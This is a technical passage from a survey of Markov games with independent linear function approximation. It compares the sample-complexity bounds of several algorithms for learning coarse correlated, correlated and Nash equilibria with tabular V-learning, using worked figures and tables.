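The unknown coefficients $\theta$ depend on the step, on $V$ and on the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$. A tabular game fits this model with one feature for each pair of a state and one of the player's own actions, so $d=S\max_iA_i$. In the running example, $d=50$ for any number of players, whereas a model of joint actions needs 31,250 features for five players.

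Cui, Zhang and Du proposed this model in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023), and Wang and colleagues proposed it independently. The model also covers congestion games, where a player who may use any combination of $F$ facilities has $2^F$ actions but needs only one feature per facility. Algorithms for the model find a CCE with bounds that have no factor growing with the number of joint actions. On the two-player table, however, the best of these bounds is still a billion times that of V-learning.

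### What the model assumes about the other players

How restrictive the equation is depends heavily on which policies $\pi_{-i}$ it has to hold for. If it had to hold for every Markov policy, then at each step there could be at most $d$ states in which the other players' actions affect player $i$. This is because changing the other players' policy in only one such state changes player $i$'s averaged values in that state and nowhere else. The changes for different states are therefore linearly independent, and since they are all linear in the same $d$ features, there can be at most $d$ of them. Wang and colleagues call such games "essentially tabular".

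They therefore require linearity only when the others use linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the largest $\langle\phi_j(s,a_j),w\rangle$ for some vector $w$. Such a policy acts the same way in states with the same features, so it can't be changed in just one of them. Cui and colleagues require approximate linearity for the policies their algorithm evaluates. If the linear model is off by at most $\nu$ over an episode, the final gap is at most $\varepsilon+4\nu$. Both conditions hold automatically in the tabular case. Elsewhere, Cui and colleagues' condition is hard to check in advance, because it depends on which policies the algorithm will evaluate.

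### Why old data go stale

With features of the joint action, an old transition is still a valid sample from $P_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf a)$, but with a player's own features, it is a sample from an average over what the other players were doing at the time. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent plays heads 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Averaged over all of training, heads wins half the time for the player who wants to match, even though it wins only 10% of the time in the second half.

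V-learning favours recent visits to a state, and its final policy replays those visits. This approach requires many visits to the same state, but in a very large game the players may see most states once or never.

Policy replay, which Wang and colleagues also use in the tabular setting, reuses stored policies instead of old data. The players follow a stored policy until they reach step $h$. There, one player chooses an action uniformly at random while the others use their current strategies, so the sample reflects how the others play now. Each player explores once per round, so a round takes $m$ episodes.

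Updating the players' strategies after each round is harder with features than with a table. Running a separate bandit algorithm in every state could produce policies outside the linear argmax class, and the model may not hold for those policies. A single standard algorithm for all states would control only the average regret over states, so a deviating player could steer the game toward states where regret is high.

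Wang and colleagues' solution is Expected Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. Each player adds up its estimated coefficient vectors, adds random noise to the sum, and takes the action that scores highest. The same vector determines the action in every state, so the policy is a mixture of linear argmax policies, and the regret is low in each state separately.

### When to switch policies

To decide when the players have gathered enough new information to justify a new policy, AVLPR, the accelerated version of policy replay, tracks for each player and step

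$$\Psi_{i,h}=\log\det\Big(I+\frac1{A_i}\sum_{s}\sum_{a_i}\phi_i(s,a_i)\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\Big),$$

where the first sum runs over the states that the players have reached at step $h$ with the policies learned so far. It relearns the policy when one of these numbers has risen by 1 since the last time. In $T$ iterations, each can rise to at most about $d\log T$, so $m$ players and $H$ steps cause about $dmH$ revisions, up to logarithms.

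Let $L$ measure the difficulty of estimation, in the sense that the errors at one step add up to about $\sqrt{LT}$ over $T$ iterations. For a gap of ε, the algorithm needs $T=H^2L/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, and each revision replays about that many rounds for every step. The total number of episodes is of order

$$\underbrace{\frac{H^2L}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{rounds}}\times\underbrace{H}_{\text{steps}}\times\underbrace{m}_{\text{turns}}\times\underbrace{dmH}_{\text{revisions}}\;=\;\frac{m^2H^6d^4\max_iA_i^5}{\varepsilon^2},$$

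because $L$ is $H^2d^3\max_iA_i^5$. The factor of $d^3$ is the same as for linear models of joint actions.

The five powers of $\max_iA_i$ correspond to a factor of $A^{5/2}$ in the gap, where $A=\max_iA_i$. One factor of $A$ arises because the proof adds up errors over all the player's actions. A factor of $\sqrt A$ comes from covering all possible states, since the proof describes each state by $A$ feature vectors. The last factor of $A$ comes from exploring at random, because the bonus covers the most uncertain action, which the player tries only once in $A$ rounds.

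### Avoiding the powers of A with larger batches

Cui and colleagues also replay policies, but learn the strategies differently. Since one procedure controls everyone, it can hold the other players' strategies fixed for a whole batch of episodes and estimate the values of all of a player's actions by regression. An ordinary full-information algorithm is then enough, with no need for a bandit algorithm. The exploring player also follows a stored policy at step $h$ instead of acting at random. The number of episodes is

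$$\frac{m^4H^{10}d^4\log(\max_iA_i)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

The number of actions now enters the bound only through a logarithm, but halving the target gap $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many episodes. This is because low regret requires order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and each round needs a new batch of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, for a total of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. For a correlated equilibrium (CE), the bound has an additional factor of $\max_i A_i$, the largest number of actions any player has.

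Cui and colleagues use the same model to learn Nash equilibria in potential games. Each of the $m$ players learns a best response to the others' fixed policies, and then only the player who would gain most changes policy. Every change raises the potential by order $\varepsilon$, and the potential is at most $mH$, so there are at most order $mH/\varepsilon$ changes. Each best response takes $H^6d^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the total is $m^2H^7d^4/\varepsilon^3$. For congestion games, the total is $m^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $m^{12}F^6/\varepsilon^6$ for the previous decentralised method.

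### Gap estimates that depend on the data

In *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, Dai, Cui and Du (2024) combine the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate with a logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. They start from AVLPR, which needs a fixed formula that, with high probability, gives an upper bound on how much each player could gain in each state.

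If players explore with their own strategies instead of at random, proving such a bound runs into an open problem about adversarial contextual linear bandits. In these bandits, a player sees a state, chooses an action and suffers a loss that is linear in known features, with coefficients that may change arbitrarily. Known algorithms keep the expected regret low, but nobody has shown how to guarantee low regret with high probability.

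If a player rarely tries a combination of features, a single observed loss for that combination can change the estimated loss by as much as order $K$ after $K$ rounds. Such observations are rare enough to do little harm on average, but the usual high-probability inequalities add the largest possible error to the bound, which makes it useless.

Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the gap estimate be random. It must still exceed the true gap with high probability, but only its expectation has to be small. They run the learning procedure several times and, in each state, keep the strategies from the run with the smallest total estimate over the players. By Markov's inequality, a run's total exceeds twice its expectation with probability at most ½, so the probability that this happens in all of 20 runs is at most about one in a million. Choosing the smallest estimate is safe because,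 with high probability, every run's estimates are upper bounds on the true gaps.

The estimates must also account for the error for the best action, which the player does not know. Dai and colleagues give each action a bonus that depends on the largest possible error for that action, divided by $K$. The bonus can be large for an action the player rarely takes, but its average over the actions the player takes stays small.

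The resulting bound is

$$\frac{m^4H^6d^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. It hides a logarithm of the number of states, because the choice between runs has to succeed in every state. Go has up to $3^{361}$ positions, whose logarithm is only about 400, but with infinitely many states the theorem as it stands gives no finite bound.

### The bounds on a table

Substituting $d=SA$, where $A=\max_iA_i$, gives the following figures for a gap of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third row instead uses $d=S\prod_iA_i$ and shows the general-sum bound for linear features of the joint action.

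| | Episodes on a table | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 million | 5 million |
| AVLPR for tables | $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 500 million | 500 million |
| Joint features | $H^5S^3(\prod_iA_i)^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^{12}$ | $3.1\times10^{18}$ |
| Cui and colleagues | $m^4H^{10}S^4A^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{18}$ | $3.9\times10^{19}$ |
| Wang and colleagues, linear | $m^2H^6S^4A^9/\varepsilon^2$ | $7.8\times10^{16}$ | $4.9\times10^{17}$ |
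| Dai and colleagues | $m^4H^6S^5A^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{17}$ |

With two players, joint features give a far smaller bound than any of the methods with own features. With five players, the bounds of Wang and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues are both smaller than the joint-feature bound. The older of these two bounds is the smaller one from eight players on, because it has a factor of $m^2$ instead of $m^4$.

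### Where the factor of a billion comes from

We can split the excess over V-learning by comparing the linear algorithms with tabular AVLPR, which uses the same replay scheme. Each column gives the factors for the two-player example.

| Source | Wang and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Markov output, already on a table | $HS=100$ | $HS=100$ |
| Separate replay for each player | $m^2A=20$ | $m^2A=20$ |
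| Estimation in $d$ dimensions | $d^2A^5=7.8$ million | $d^3=125{,}000$ |
| Choosing one run for all players | none | $m^2=4$ |
| Total | 16 billion | 1 billion |

The first factor is the price that AVLPR already pays on a table for a Markov policy.

Features increase the overhead of replay. In the tabular case, all the players learn about the state they reach from the same episode, and the algorithm revises its policy whenever the visits to some state have doubled, which happens about $SH$ times, up to logarithmic factors. With features, the players may need to explore different things, so they take turns, and each can trigger revisions. The number of revisions then depends on $d=SA$ instead of $S$. With five players, the factor for replay rises from 20 to 125, and the factor for choosing one run rises from 4 to 25.

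Estimation accounts for most of the excess. A factor of $d=50$ is unavoidable for a bound that depends only on $d$, because the model includes single-agent linear problems, whose lower bound is $d$ times the tabular one. The analysis of Dai and colleagues loses a factor of $d^3$, and no known result shows that the remaining $d^2=2{,}500$ is necessary.

Much of the sample requirement seems to come from having to return to earlier states by playing. Dai and colleagues report that the method of Fan and colleagues (2024) needs only $m^2d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ samples when a simulator can restart from any state visited before. With two players that is 10 billion samples, 500,000 times fewer than the bound without a simulator.

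Giving each player its own features helps only if the number of features $d$ is far below the size of the player's table. In the two-player example with a million states, each player's table has 5 million entries per step. With up to 199 features, the bound of Dai and colleagues is smaller than AVLPR's bound for tables, but it is smaller than V-learning's only with 7 or fewer.

### General classes for each player

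Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for general function classes, in which each player has its own candidate value functions and policies. In the tabular case, where a suitable version of the eluder dimension is about $SA$ for each player, their bound becomes roughly $mH^8S^3A^3/\varepsilon^4$ episodes. With two players this is $2.5\times10^{13}$ episodes, fewer than any of the linear bounds that give each player its own features.

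The lower figure is for a weaker equilibrium, in which players may deviate only to policies in their own set, all of which are Markov. Wang and colleagues construct games in which no player can gain by deviating to a Markov policy, but a player who remembers earlier moves could gain at least $H/4$. The algorithm also keeps a separate weight for each of a player's policies, and the running example has about $10^{70}$ of them.

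### Sample complexity, not regret

None of these results bounds equilibrium regret. Wang and colleagues prove that the gaps of the policies in the $T$ iterations add up to at most order $\sqrt{H^2LT}$, which they call a "regret" guarantee, in quotation marks. The sum leaves out the replay episodes, so it counts only about one episode in 20,000 in the two-player example and about one in 125,000 with five players. In the replay episodes, the players follow old policies, act at random or try out unfinished strategies, so the gap may be large. The number of replay episodes grows in proportion to the number of iterations, so the full regret could be linear.

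The players can still explore first and then commit to what they learned. With the bound of Dai and colleagues, this gives a regret of about $368{,}000K^{2/3}$ in the two-player example, exactly 1,000 times the figure for V-learning. With the $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate of Cui and colleagues, the regret bound grows faster, as $K^{4/5}$.

### Robust games

In May 2026 Gai and Shi extended own features to robust games. With a simulator, their algorithm finds a robust CCE from order

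$$\frac{H^9d^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

transitions per player. For each player it first selects at most $d(d+1)/2$ pairs of a state and an own action, chosen so that accurate estimates there give accurate estimates everywhere. With 50 features that is at most 1,275 pairs, even if the game has infinitely many states.

On the running example's table, the bound is $1.25\times10^{14}$ transitions per player. Gai and Shi list the corresponding tabular bound as $H^7S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ when the players allow for only small distances, which is $5\times10^8$ transitions per player. The first bound is therefore larger by a factor of $H^2d^2=250{,}000$. Neither algorithm has to explore or replay anything, so even with a simulator, treating the table as a linear model increases the bound for current methods by a factor of $d^2$.

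Without a simulator, the cost is much higher. If every trajectory counts, the $\sqrt T$ bound discussed earlier, which is $H^2d\max_iA_i\sqrt T$ for general features, becomes a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{mH^{13}d^6\max_iA_i^6}{\varepsilon^6},$$

or $5\times10^{27}$ for the two-player example. The players must also be able to sample from worst-case versions of the environment, not only from the true one.

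The claim to handle infinitely many states also needs qualification. Gai and Shi state the linear condition for every joint policy, not just for a restricted class. By the earlier argument, the other players' actions can then affect a given player in at most $d$ states per step. In all the remaining states, however many there are, that player faces a single-agent problem.
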